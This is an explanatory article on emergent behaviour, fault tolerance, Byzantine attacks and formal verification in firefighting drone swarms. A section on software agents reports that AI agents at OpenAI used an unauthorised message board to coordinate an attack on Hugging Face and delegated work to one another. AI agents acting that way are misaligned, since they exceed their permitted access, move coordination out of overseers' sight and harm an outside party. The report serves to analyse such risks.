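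Drones that follow local rules have not yet worked at anything near the scale of a fire. Innocente and Grasso's simulated swarm needed about 100 drones, each carrying 120 kg of water, to put out a small grass fire reliably. Balázs and colleagues have flown that many drones together, and Dryad has built a drone that carries up to 100 litres, but nobody has flown 100 drones that each carry that much. A hundred heavy drones using the same airspace and refill stations around a moving fire would interact in ways that a trial with two or five drones cannot show.

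## Why can a swarm behave in ways its designers did not expect?

A trial with five drones can be a poor guide to how a hundred will behave, because a group's behaviour doesn't always change in proportion to its size. The group can do something nobody planned even when every drone is working and following its rules correctly.

### Drones that recruit drones

When drones at a fire recruit others, each recruit can bring in more. Engineers call this positive feedback. Suppose a drone at the fire recruits others at rate $r$ while nearly all the rest are free, and leaves at rate $l$. If a share $x$ of the swarm is at the fire, only the remaining $1-x$ can still join, so the share changes at the rate

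$$\dot{x} = r\,x(1-x) - l\,x$$

The share $x$ stops changing when it is zero or when $r(1-x)$ equals $l$, which gives $x = 1 - l/r$. If $r$ is at most $l$, drones leave faster than they recruit replacements, and the share falls to zero. If $r$ is larger, the share settles at $1 - l/r$.

The table assumes that a drone stays for ten minutes on average, so $l$ is 0.1 per minute.

| $r$ divided by $l$ | Share that stays at the fire | Change in a small group | Chance that recruitment by one drone dies out |
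|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | Halves every 69 minutes | 100% |
| 1.1 | 9% | Doubles every 69 minutes | 91% |
| 2 | 50% | Doubles every 7 minutes | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | Doubles every 3.5 minutes | 33% |

The last column accounts for chance, which the equation leaves out. A drone that finds a fire alone may leave before it recruits anyone, and so may its first few recruits. In a large swarm, the chance that they all leave this way is $l/r$ when $r$ is above $l$. Two identical trials at $r = 2l$ can therefore end differently, one with half the swarm at the fire and the other with nobody there. Near the threshold, success and failure also look alike in a short trial. In ten minutes, a small group shrinks by about 10% at $r = 0.9l$ and grows by about 10% at $r = 1.1l$.

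Designers can learn little about how a swarm behaves on one side of the threshold by testing it on the other. Suppose that $r$ is proportional to the number of drones over the forest, because a recruiter reaches more drones when more are present, and that $r = 0.9l$ with 20 drones. Trials with 5, 10 and 20 drones would all end with nobody at the fire, and the designers might conclude that the drones don't gather. But about three drones would stay at the fire in a swarm of 25, and about 23 in a swarm of 45.

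A team that tests only above the threshold can be misled too. If smoke blocks some messages and $r$ falls from $3l$ to $2l$, the share of robots at the fire drops from 67% to 50%, a seemingly mild loss. Another fall of the same size, from $2l$ to $l$, reduces the share to zero.

At $r = 2l$, half the swarm could also gather at a hot rock and stay there. One remedy is to make each drone leave twice as fast when it detects no flames. This raises the leaving rate at the rock to $r$, so no drones stay.

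### How noise breaks up a flock

Thresholds also appear in how groups move. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995), in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated particles that all move at the same constant speed and follow one rule. At each step, a particle takes the average direction of all particles within a fixed radius, including itself, and adds a random error between $-\eta/2$ and $\eta/2$. This is Reynolds's alignment rule without separation or cohesion. They measured order by

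$$v_a = \frac{1}{Nv}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{v}_i\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of particles, $v$ is their speed and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the velocity of particle $i$. The value is near 0 when the particles move in random directions and near 1 when they all move the same way.

When 300 particles were close together and made small errors, nearly all of them ended up moving in the same direction, although the rule doesn't specify which. Particles that were spread out formed separate groups that moved in different directions. When the particles were close together but made large errors, they moved mostly at random.

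For particles averaging about 1.3 neighbours each, Vicsek and colleagues estimated that order disappears in a very large system when $\eta$ reaches 2.9 radians, which means errors of up to 83° either way. Just below this threshold, $v_a$ grows in proportion to $(\eta_c-\eta)^{0.45}$, where $\eta_c$ is the threshold. Moving ten times as far below the threshold makes the group only 2.8 times as orderly, so much of the change happens close to it. *Interplay of sync and swarm* (2025) explains that, at a fixed level of noise, there is also a critical density below which no common direction forms. A flock of drones could therefore lose its order because gusts and compass errors increase, or because the drones spread out.

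Researchers have since disputed how sudden the change is. According to *Self-Propelled Collective Motion with Multiplicative Scalar Noise* (2024), order appears abruptly in large systems, and the 1995 results showed a smooth change because too few particles were simulated. The review *Collective motion* (2010) reports that whether the change is abrupt depends on how the noise enters the model and how fast the particles move. In the 2024 paper's own version of the model, a clear jump appeared with about 16,000 particles, so a swarm of 100 drones would more likely show a steep decline than a jump.

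Order may also not last. *Small noise may diversify collective motion in Vicsek model* (Chen, 2014) proved that the model keeps switching between order and disorder at any level of noise and any density. The time between switches can be far longer than a mission, but a flock that has stayed together for an hour may still break up later.

### Reacting to old information

Delay can change the pattern a rule produces. *Collective motion patterns of swarms with delay coupling* (Szwaykowska, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) describes a swarm of four real robots and 46 simulated ones. Each robot tried to keep a speed of 12 cm/s and was drawn towards where the others had been 2.5 seconds earlier. The group settled into a ring, although the robots weren't explicitly programmed to form one.

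A simple calculation explains the size of the ring. When the robots are spread around it, their average position stays still, so each robot is drawn towards a fixed centre. It circles at the radius $R$ where this attraction, $\alpha R$, equals the acceleration needed to keep turning, $v^2/R$:

$$R = \frac{v}{\sqrt{\alpha}} = \frac{0.12}{\sqrt{0.04}} = 0.6 \text{ metres}$$

Szwaykowska and colleagues predicted the same radius. The delay makes it harder for the robots to travel together instead, because robots moving side by side at 12 cm/s would each be drawn towards a point 30 cm behind the group.

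The same rule and delay can produce more than one pattern. *Capturing pattern bi-stability dynamics in delay-coupled swarms* (2013) reports that the outcome can depend on where the robots start and on random disturbances. *Unstable oscillations and bistability in delay-coupled swarms* (2020) adds that a swarm can switch from one pattern to another, and that slow links and relayed messages naturally cause such delays in robots. Testers therefore need to start the swarm from many arrangements, even if the first trial succeeds.

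Delay can also keep drones from dividing their work evenly. Suppose 20 drones are fighting two equally large fires, and once a minute they all receive the same report of how many drones are at each. Each drone at the more crowded fire then moves to the other with a probability of one half. If 15 drones start at the first fire and five at the second, about seven or eight move, and the second fire becomes the crowded one. A minute later, about six move back. On average, the swarm never balances, and ends up with about 13 drones at one fire and seven at the other, with the crowded fire switching every minute. If each drone moves with a probability of only 0.1, the average imbalance shrinks to about one drone. Making the drones respond more strongly to the imbalance would increase it.

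### When sensible rules interfere

A rule for moving as a group and a rule for avoiding collisions can each work well alone but fail together. In *The impact of catastrophic collisions and collision avoidance on a swarming behavior*, Taylor and Nowzari (2019) applied the ring-forming rule to simulated robots with physical bodies. In the original simulation, some robots could circle clockwise and others anticlockwise because they passed through one another. Real robots would crash, so Taylor and Nowzari added four methods of collision avoidance, one at a time, to a simulated swarm of 20 robots.

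Collision avoidance can keep a swarm from forming the ring it was meant to form. When robots limited how fast they approached each other, large ones jammed together in a clump and stopped. When each robot instead chose the safe velocity closest to its intended one, large robots kept moving but formed what Taylor and Nowzari call an "unplanned flock". Two simpler methods push robots apart or steer them past one another. With these, the robots crashed if the avoidance was too weak and scattered if it was too strong.

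Taylor and Nowzari tried 100 levels of caution for each of 625 combinations of robot size and sensing range. Even at the best level, larger robots formed worse rings. In many cases, adding robots improved the ring at first and then spoiled it. The avoidance methods also relied on current information about nearby robots, and Taylor and Nowzari suspect that realistic communication would make the rings even worse. They recommend designing the group's behaviour and its collision avoidance together. The success rates in Innocente and Grasso's fire simulations may therefore not hold for drones that must avoid collisions.

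Drones can also obstruct one another when each takes its own best route. *Swarm Formation Morphing for Congestion Aware Collision Avoidance* (2020) considers drones that all fly round the nearest end of an obstacle, which can cause congestion. Suppose 16 of 20 drones are nearer the left end, and only one drone can pass each end every two seconds. The left queue takes 32 seconds to clear. If six of those drones went right instead, both queues would clear in 20 seconds, so the whole swarm would get past sooner as long as the detour took less than 12 seconds.

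### Conditions missing from the design

Designers can test only the conditions they think of. While Vega and colleagues were testing their circling robots, one faulty robot repeatedly failed to detect the robot ahead of it and drifted inwards. The circle broke apart and had to form again.

The group then simulated swarms in which one robot followed a different rule. If that robot turned on the spot at three times the normal rate whenever it saw no other robots, it moved to the centre while the others circled it. Vega and colleagues call this pattern a "Bulls-eye", and they found it only because a real robot had misbehaved. A rule that works for identical robots can therefore give a different result when one behaves differently.

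A swarm's behaviour also depends on its surroundings. *Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving swarms with limited sensing* (2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce controllers for simulated robots that moved towards the brightest part of an arena. The robots circled until they sensed a difference in brightness, headed for the light and circled again when they reached it. They sometimes split into groups that later merged. The researchers had not designed any of this group movement into the controllers. The robots also collided more often in smaller arenas, so a test in a large open field could miss a problem that appears when smoke forces drones into a narrow valley.

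### Four manoeuvres above a fire

Unprogrammed behaviour can also appear in a wildfire system with only two drones. *Hierarchical Framework for Optimizing Wildfire Surveillance and Suppression using Human-Autonomous Teaming* (Al-Husseini, Wray and Kochenderfer, 2024) simulated two drones watching a fire of up to about ten acres while a crewed helicopter dropped water every five minutes. Once a minute, each drone could hover or move one step in any of six directions. A single planner chose both drones' moves together, so they were a centrally tasked fleet and not a swarm.

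The planner looked for moves with the highest score:

$$R = R_o - P_u - P_m - P_i$$

The reward $R_o$ is higher when the drones look at places near the fire that they haven't seen recently. The planner subtracts a penalty $P_u$ if the drones are too close together, a larger penalty $P_m$ if either is too close to the helicopter's expected path, and a small penalty $P_i$ for distance from the place where the fire started. Al-Husseini and colleagues describe four manoeuvres that resulted:

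- **Dispersion:** both drones leave to make room for the helicopter and return as soon as it has gone.
- **Loitering:** one drone stays away from the fire while the other moves freely around it.
- **Circling:** the drones follow each other in a circle.
- **Stacking:** one drone flies high above the other, so one has a wide view and the other a detailed one.

The score explains much of this. The drones disperse because staying near the helicopter's path lowers the score more than the view raises it. Loitering was typical of the early stages, when the fire is small and a second drone would have little to see and would have to fly close to the first. Stacking keeps the drones apart vertically while both watch the fire. Circling probably occurs because the reward for looking at a place grows with the time since a drone last saw it. Al-Husseini and colleagues call these behaviours emergent, although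 a single planner chose both drones' moves.

Such behaviour can be useful, harmless or dangerous, depending on the conditions. Dispersion is useful if the helicopter follows the expected path, but the drones may move into its way if it comes from another direction. Loitering is harmless above one small fire, but it wastes a drone if embers start a second fire nearby. Stacking gives two useful views, but the simulation leaves out smoke and flame height, and in a real fire the lower drone could burn.

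A penalty also discourages an action without preventing it. If flying near the helicopter loses 50 points and the view from there earns 60, the planner will send the drone. The planner ruled out any plan that put both drones in the same block of airspace, but it only deducted points for flying near the helicopter. Al-Husseini and colleagues recommend a separate system on each drone that reacts to nearby aircraft much more often than once a minute. Without one, the drones keep clear of the helicopter only when that improves the score.

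### Unpredicted is not the same as unpredictable

A behaviour is unpredicted if nobody foresaw it, and unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen it even with a good model. Many surprises in swarms are only unpredicted. The recruitment threshold and the radius of the delayed ring each follow from a line of algebra, and Vega and colleagues could simulate the bulls-eye once they knew what to look for. Engineers can study such a surprise, reproduce it and then prevent or use it. They can't find every one in advance, because a swarm has too many possible combinations of positions and conditions to try them all.

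Other features remain hard to predict even with a good model. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow quickly. If an error in the drones' positions doubles every ten seconds, an error of 1 cm grows to about 10 metres in 100 seconds. Measuring the starting positions ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 33 seconds, so nobody could predict each drone's exact position ten minutes ahead.

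Even then, engineers may be able to predict group averages, as with the stick-pulling robots, but chance can limit these predictions too. When one drone finds a fire and $r$ is $2l$, the model gives a 50% chance that recruitment takes hold, but it can't predict whether recruitment will take hold on a particular day. A fire service needs to know how often each outcome occurs, which a single successful flight can't show.

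### How software agents differ from robots

Software can produce similar surprises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that making each AI system safe isn't enough, because systems that adapt to one another create risks that none of them poses alone. The causes it lists include feedback loops, chaos, sudden changes in group behaviour and conditions the systems did not meet in training. Its example of feedback is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. Later studies concluded that the programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The paper acknowledges that most research on such instability uses small, abstract games and simple AI systems.

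They also argue that a group could gain abilities or goals that no member has. A termite colony can build a mound even though a single termite may be unable to, and treating the mound as the colony's goal helps to predict what the colony does. They called this idea speculative for advanced AI, and as of February 2025 they knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had acted as a single agent in this way.

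Eighteen months later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described how AI agents at OpenAI had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on another company, Hugging Face. The agents also delegated work to one another, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). This is strong evidence that software agents can organise themselves in harmful ways, but coordination alone doesn't show that the group had a goal of its own.

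Those agents were language models, which can make plans, write new kinds of message and find new uses for their tools. Most robots in swarm experiments have a fixed policy, a short list of possible actions and messages in a set format. They can jam together, circle a hot rock or abandon a fire, but they can't decide to set up a message board. Their unexpected behaviour comes from the way fixed rules interact with physical conditions such as crowding, delay and wind, so engineers can often reproduce it by simulating the same rules. The behaviour of language-model agents is harder to reproduce because they can invent a new strategy in response to a test.

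Robots that query a language model during flight, like those in LLM2Swarm, have both sources of unexpected behaviour. Designers can limit what such drones arrange with each other by allowing only a fixed set of messages, such as a position, a temperature and a request for water, instead of free text.

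## What happens when some robots fail or send false information?

A swarm can jam or abandon a fire even when all its robots work correctly. On a long mission, some robots will also break down, and some may send wrong information. Supporters of swarms expect the remaining robots to make up for this. Suppose a job needs at least $k$ of $N$ robots, and each robot works with probability $p$, whatever happens to the others. The group then succeeds with probability

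$$R=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{N-i}$$

If ten robots each work with probability 0.9 and the job needs eight of them, the probability $R$ that enough robots work is about 93%. Adding two more robots raises it to 99.6%. The formula assumes that robots fail independently and that a failed robot has no further effect on the others, but neither assumption is safe at a fire.

### Dead robots and broken ones

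In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) analysed how six kinds of fault would affect five group behaviours in a swarm of wireless robots that had to surround a beacon. In 15 of the 30 combinations, a few faulty robots had no effect on the swarm, and in nine the effect was minor. In the six serious cases, a robot could no longer travel but kept communicating. Complete power failure harmed the swarm least, although it is the worst fault for an individual robot.

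Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the effect of robot failures on ten e-pucks moving towards a light by emergent taxis. This method works even though no robot can sense the light's direction, but it needs at least five robots. They disabled one or two robots on the way and measured how long the others took to leave the disabled robots behind, with ten runs for each fault.

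| Fault | Average time to get away (s) |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 |
| One robot without power | 387 |
| Two robots without power | 453 |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 |

The difference made by one dead robot was small enough to be due to chance, but one robot with failed motors more than doubled the time the swarm took. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs. In the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

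Robots with failed motors hold the others back because they keep signalling. Each robot flashes an infrared light, and a robot that hasn't had to avoid another robot for 2.5 seconds turns towards the middle of the flashes around it. This rule keeps the group together, but it also makes robots keep turning back towards a neighbour that can flash but not move. A robot without power stops flashing, so the others steer around it like any other obstacle.

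Water-carrying drones could have the same problem. In an earlier example, a burning patch went out only if four drones each dropped ten litres on it within a minute. If one of the four has a jammed valve but still broadcasts that it is at the fire, the patch gets 30 litres and keeps burning. No other drone comes, because the swarm counts four drones there. If the drone crashed instead, it would stop broadcasting, and another could take its place.

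### Why adding robots can make it worse

A larger swarm of this kind is wider and moves more slowly. Bjerknes and Winfield took its diameter as $D\sqrt{N}$ and its speed as $C/\sqrt{N}$, where $D$ and $C$ are constants. On average, the swarm must travel half its diameter to leave a broken robot behind, which takes

$$t_s=\frac{D\sqrt{N}/2}{C/\sqrt{N}}=\frac{D}{2C}\,N$$

The time a swarm needs to recover from a failure is proportional to the number of robots, $N$, and was about 88 seconds per robot in one experiment. A larger swarm therefore has both more robots that might fail and more time for them to fail before it recovers, so the expected number of new failures during recovery grows roughly with $N^2$. The number of failures the swarm can tolerate grows only with $N$, since Bjerknes and Winfield put it at 10% of the robots.

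The table applies their model, assuming that a robot runs for eight hours on average before its motors fail.

| Robots | Time to get away (minutes) | Expected failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Chance that the swarm keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 60 | 88 | 10 | 6 | 11% |

Only the time for ten robots was measured. The eight-hour robot lifetime comes from records of other robots, and the 10% limit may not hold in larger swarms. In the model, extending that lifetime to 24 hours increases the size of the largest swarm that is 90% reliable from about 20 robots to 70.

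Winfield and Nembrini wrote that fault tolerance in swarms comes "for free", although they recommended measures against partial failures. Bjerknes and Winfield later concluded that large swarms can't work without an active way of dealing with faulty members, which they compare to an immune system.

Failures do less damage when each robot can do part of the job alone than when the job depends on robots interacting. *Fast Uniform Dispersion of a Crash-prone Swarm* (2019) analyses robots that spread out over an unknown area and often crash on the way. With a simple local rule, they still cover the area, and their performance declines gradually as crashes become more common. Drones that search separate parts of a forest should therefore cope with losses better than drones that have to drop water together.

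A fire service can find out whether its faulty drones do more harm than good by using a measure from *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023):

$$FT = \%\Delta P_F - \%\Delta P_S$$

Here $\%\Delta P_F$ is the change in performance when $m$ faulty robots stay in the swarm, and $\%\Delta P_S$ is the change when those $m$ robots are removed. Suppose a swarm of 20 drones delivers 20% less water when two have jammed valves, but only 10% less when those two stay on the ground. $FT$ is then −10 percentage points, so the two faulty drones should land.

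### Detecting faults in a neighbour

Robots must notice that another robot is faulty before they can ignore or ground it. Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) based a detection method on fireflies that flash in time with one another. Each robot flashes its lights and adjusts its timing to match its neighbours'. Once the robots flash together, one that stays dark stands out. According to *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, a summary by their laboratory, IRIDIA in Brussels, real and simulated robots detected failed neighbours correctly and quickly.

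Checking whether a robot still flashes doesn't by itself detect one whose motors have failed but whose lights still work. Christensen, in *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, suggests that a robot that detects a fault in itself should stop flashing. It would then look dead to the others, which is the safer kind of failure. But some robots won't recognise their own faults.

False alarms are the other difficulty, because the robots treat every missing flash as a fault. Drones would use radio messages instead of flashes, and some messages get lost. Suppose each drone broadcasts once a second, one message in ten is lost at random, and a listener assumes a fault after three missing messages in a row. The listener will raise about three false alarms an hour for every drone it monitors. If it waits for six missing messages in a row, it will raise about one every 300 hours, but it will take three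 seconds longer to detect a real fault. However, a drone that flies behind a ridge for ten seconds loses ten messages in a row, so the listener will wrongly report it as faulty under either rule.

*Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) tested a way for robots to detect faults in one another, using a simulation of 20 e-pucks with noisy sensors. Each robot watches its neighbours over ten-second periods and records six yes-or-no features of each one's behaviour, such as whether it is moving and whether it has others close by. An algorithm modelled on the immune system accepts behaviour that is common nearby and flags behaviour that is rare. The robots then vote on which neighbours are faulty. CORDIS's *Novel fault-detection technology for environmental monitoring by robot teams*, a summary of an EU project that used such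 an algorithm, reports detection within three minutes in more than 90% of tests. A faulty drone flying at 72 km/h could travel 3.6 km in that time.

Tarapore and colleagues report few false alarms, but a swarm could still flag a useful drone as faulty, since one that has just found a fire also behaves unlike the drones around it. Their system can be set to raise fewer false alarms by detecting faults more slowly, but the right balance depends on how common faults are. Suppose two of 100 drones are faulty, and a detector catches 90% of faulty drones but also flags 5% of healthy ones. It flags about seven drones, about five of which are healthy. Before grounding a flagged drone, the swarm could test it by having it make a turn or release a little water while another drone monitors it.

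International Fire and Safety Journal's *Firefighting UAV swarm study outlines AI inspection and cyber defence approach* describes a design by Alotaibi and Alrasheedi (2026) in which a sixth drone inspects five working drones for damage. It photographs them every two minutes, or every 30 seconds near a fire, and sends the pictures to an online image-recognition service. It alerts the ground station if the service reports damage with more than 80% confidence. At the faster rate, five drones need 600 inspections an hour, so if 1% of them wrongly reported damage, there would be six false alerts an hour. The inspections also stop if the sixth drone fails or loses its connection. The tests did not use live fire.

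Another approach is to act before a fault occurs. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) notes that many faults develop gradually, and compares repairing robots early with waiting until they fail. Early repair did as well or better in almost all the cases tested. A drone whose motor draws more current on each flight could therefore go in for service before the motor fails. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) focuses on what happens after a failure. When some robots failed in its search-and-rescue tests, the others took over the searching, relaying and responding. The paper describes these tests as representative examples, not a guarantee for the worst case.

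### One wrong drone among twenty

A Byzantine robot sends wrong or inconsistent information, either deliberately or because of a fault, such as a sensor stuck on one value. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors.

Suppose 20 drones estimate how fast the edge of a fire is advancing. Each repeatedly replaces its estimate with the average of all 20, a common way of reaching agreement without a central controller. Nineteen drones start at 10 metres a minute, and one always reports the same value, $b$. The estimate $x$ of the other 19 then changes according to

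$$x_{t+1}=\frac{19\,x_t+b}{20}$$

If $b$ is zero, the estimate halves in 14 rounds and falls below half a metre per minute after 59 rounds. The 19 working drones converge on the broken one's value because it is the only drone that never changes its value.

If the drones instead average their original measurements once, the stuck sensor lowers the result only from 10 to 9.5 metres a minute, but a drone that reports 1,000 would still raise it to 59.5.

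Robust averaging limits the effect of such extreme values. To tolerate up to $F$ false reports, each drone discards the $F$ highest and $F$ lowest values and averages the rest. Suppose five drones measure the air temperature as 60, 62, 63, 65 and 400 °C. The ordinary average is 130 °C, but the average without the highest and lowest values is about 63 °C. If a false value remains, the drone has discarded $F$ values at least as high. At most $F-1$ of those are false, so at least one is genuine, and the remaining false value cannot exceed it. The same reasoning applies to the low values, so the average always lies within the range of the genuine values.

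The method needs more than $2F$ reports, so a drone that hears from only a few neighbours can't tolerate many wrong ones. Robust averaging also can't distinguish a false extreme reading from a true one. If the drone reporting 400 °C is the only one that can see the flames through the trees, the method discards the only reading that shows the fire. It therefore suits quantities that all the drones can measure, such as wind speed, but not reports of a new fire.

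A single attacker could also pretend to be many drones and send more than $F$ false reports. The sender labels recommended earlier for counting votes won't prevent this if anyone can copy them. The fire service should give each drone a secret cryptographic key before the flight, so that others can check who signed a message.

### Keeping a shared record

Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018) used a blockchain to identify Byzantine robots and exclude them. A blockchain is a shared record, and every robot keeps a copy of it. Each new block of entries contains a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so nobody can secretly change an old entry. Every robot also runs the same program on the record to decide which reports to count. In simulations of the black-and-white floor task, this approach clearly outperformed an existing decision method when some robots were Byzantine.

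The same researchers later compared several ways of reaching agreement and showed that a blockchain can stop one robot from posing as many. Their paper, *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, is part of a collection that Hamann, Schranz and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Designing Self-Organization in the Physical Realm*. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) added a token economy and tested it in simulation and with physical robots. A robot must stake tokens to submit an estimate, and it earns tokens if the estimate is close to the group's. A robot that keeps sending bad estimates runs out of tokens and loses its influence.

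Keeping the record takes memory, communication and time. If 20 drones each add a signed 200-byte report every ten seconds, the record grows by 1.4 megabytes an hour. Sending an hour of reports once takes 38 minutes over a LoRa link at 5 kilobits per second. If a ridge splits the swarm, the two groups extend different versions of the record and must reconcile them later.

A blockchain proves what a drone reported, but not that the report was true. If most of the drones mistake a hot rock for a fire, the few that are right lose their tokens. For five drones that receive one another's messages directly, signed messages and robust averaging are simpler and give much of the same protection. A blockchain makes more sense for a large swarm that works for hours, or one that combines drones from several organisations that don't fully trust one another.

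### Attacks from outside

An attacker who controls none of a swarm's drones can still disrupt it by jamming, which means using a transmitter to drown out the drones' messages. Drones can switch channels or use antennas that favour signals from certain directions, but they also need a safe rule to follow when no messages get through. For example, a drone could finish searching its own area without dropping its water and return after a set time. The rule also protects against ordinary radio failures, which are probably more common than jamming.

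False positioning signals can mislead every drone in an area at once. Satellite signals are weak near the ground, so a nearby transmitter can override them with an imitation. Receivers that pick up a simple imitation from one transmitter all calculate nearly the same position. Drones that measure their distances from one another by radio would detect the error, because those distances wouldn't match the calculated positions. Motion sensors and landmarks in camera images provide further checks. A drone that finds a mismatch should stop marking the shared map.

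Attackers can also alter messages in transit between drones. Alotaibi and Alrasheedi's design divides the network into separate parts for different roles and changes the routes messages take. According to International Fire and Safety Journal, this reduced the success rate of attacks in a network simulation. Dividing the network limits an intruder's reach, but drones should still verify signatures because an intruder may be in their part of the network.

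Poisoned updates corrupt what the drones learn. In federated learning, a drone can gain influence by exaggerating how many images it trained on. If two honest drones used 100 and 300 images and a third falsely claims 10,000, the third drone's update gets 96% of the weight in the merged model. The service can cap each drone's share and combine the updates with robust averaging. It should also keep the previous model so it can switch back. Testing the merged model on known fires detects a general loss of accuracy, but a carefully poisoned model could pass and still miss one kind of fire.

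### Smoke affects many drones at once

Winfield and Nembrini argued that a swarm has no single point whose failure affects all the robots. They considered only faults inside the robots and assumed these occur independently. At a fire, however, the drones share the same hot, smoky air and often carry the same type of sensor.

The effect on reliability can be large even if each drone still works 90% of the time on average. Suppose heavy smoke covers the site on one mission in five, and a drone's sensors work with probability 0.98 in clear air and 0.58 in heavy smoke, for an average of 0.9. These values are assumed, since the effect of smoke depends on the sensor and the fire. The table shows the chance that at least eight drones have working sensors.

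| Drones sent | If failures were independent | Average over all missions | In heavy smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 83% | 14% |
| 12 | 99.6% | 88% | 38% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

A service that tests ten drones mostly in clear air could expect them to succeed nearly every time, but they would fail on six out of seven smoky missions. Sending 20 drones solves the problem only under the calculation's assumption that each drone in the smoke fails independently. If the smoke blinds every camera at once, a hundred drones with the same camera are no better than ten.

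The drones with damaged sensors stay in the air and keep sending reports. On 86% of the smoky missions, at least three of the ten drones have faulty sensors, which is too many for robust averaging that allows for two. On 42% of the missions, at least half have faulty sensors. If the faulty drones all report no fire, a system that looks for unusual behaviour will flag the drones that can still see the fire.

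A swarm needs a way to recognise when many failures share a cause. If many drones in one area lose their readings within a minute, smoke is a more likely cause than separate breakdowns. The drones should then mark the area as unknown instead of clear, and shouldn't vote on whether the fire is out. They should send for a different type of sensor or a drone that can look from upwind.

*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) reports 50 simulated trials in which all the robots lost their vision for 30 seconds, and another 50 in which they all lost communication. But smoke can last for hours, and heat can damage a sensor permanently. Drones that return from a fire should check their cameras against a heat source of known temperature at the station before taking off again, or they may repeat the same error on the next search.

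## Can the behaviour of a whole swarm be proved correct?

Testers can try only a tiny share of the situations a swarm may meet. A mathematical proof covers every situation that a model of the swarm allows, including those nobody thought to test. To attempt a proof, engineers must first state exactly what the swarm should do, which is difficult.

### From a wish to a formula

Winfield, Sa and colleagues, in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, tried to state what it means for a swarm to stay together. Their example was the alpha algorithm, in which each robot drives forward and counts the robots in radio range. If the count falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns round. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns left or right at random and drives on.

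They used temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The formula $\Box p$ means that $p$ is true now and at every later moment, and $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ is true now or at some later moment. Together, $\Box\Diamond p$ means that $p$ will always become true again, however often it has been false. Their first property was

$$\Box\Diamond\,\big(\forall i:\ \mathrm{connected}(i)\big)$$

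or, in words, there will always be another moment when every robot has at least one other in range. The robots could still spend an hour apart between two such moments. A stronger property requires that, from some moment on, every robot always has at least $k$ neighbours. But as Winfield and colleagues point out, even this allows the swarm to split into separate groups of $k+1$ robots. If $k$ is 2, six drones could form two groups of three that fly off in opposite directions, and the formula would remain true.

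Engineers can rule out a split by requiring that, for every way of dividing the swarm into two groups, some robot in one group is in range of some robot in the other. Each possible division adds a condition, so 20 drones require 524,287 conditions.

"Every fire is reached within ten minutes" looks easier to write:

$$\Box\big(\mathrm{fire}_j \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 10}\ \mathrm{reached}_j\big)$$

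Without the limit of 10, a drone could arrive a year later and still satisfy the formula. Engineers also have to define "fire" and "reached". If "fire" begins with the alarm instead of the ignition, a slow sensor can never cause a violation. If "reached" means that a drone is within 50 metres, an empty drone counts. The formula is also true of any model in which no fire ever starts. No fire service can guarantee that a drone will arrive in every storm, so a realistic version would require arrival with a certain probability, such as 95%, in stated wind conditions.

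Winfield and colleagues distinguish safety (robots take only permitted actions) from liveness (required events eventually happen). A specification needs both, because a drone that never takes off satisfies the safety requirement but doesn't do its task.

### Searching every possibility

Model checking uses a program to search all the states of a mathematical model and see whether a property holds. If it doesn't, the program returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

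Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied this method to the alpha algorithm. They placed two or three robots on a grid of 5 by 5 to 8 by 8 squares, with opposite edges joined so that a robot could drive in one direction forever. Each robot moved one square at a time and detected others in the eight squares around it, with α set to 1. They checked whether each robot would always become connected again. This property is weaker than the first property of Winfield and colleagues, because it does not require all the robots to be connected at the same time.

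With two robots moving at the same time, the property held on every grid tried, and each check took less than a second. It failed with three robots. In one counterexample, two neighbouring robots drive north while the third, beside them, drives south. The third robot loses contact after one step and turns round. The other two are still connected to each other, so they keep going, and the third follows at the same speed, so it never catches up. The property also failed for three robots when Dixon and colleagues doubled the radio range or required two neighbours instead of one.

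A drone that turns back at 72 km/h would have the same problem if its neighbours were flying away at that speed. Nembrini, who designed the alpha algorithm, had already identified this weakness and developed an improved version, the beta algorithm. The error was therefore already known, but the model checker found it from the rules alone.

Dixon and colleagues also proved that if a failure of this type occurs on a small grid, it occurs on every larger grid. They did not prove the same for success, so the proof for two robots covers only the grids they checked.

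### Twenty drones, 95 trillion states

Model checking becomes impractical as robots are added, because each one multiplies the number of joint states. On the smallest grid, a robot can be in any of 25 squares, face any of four directions and be in either of two modes, which gives 200 states. Two robots have 40,000 joint states (200²), and three have 8 million. On the largest grid, three robots have about 134 million. Some of the three-robot checks took several hours on an ordinary computer of the time. A computer 200 times as fast could handle only one more robot on the smallest grid.

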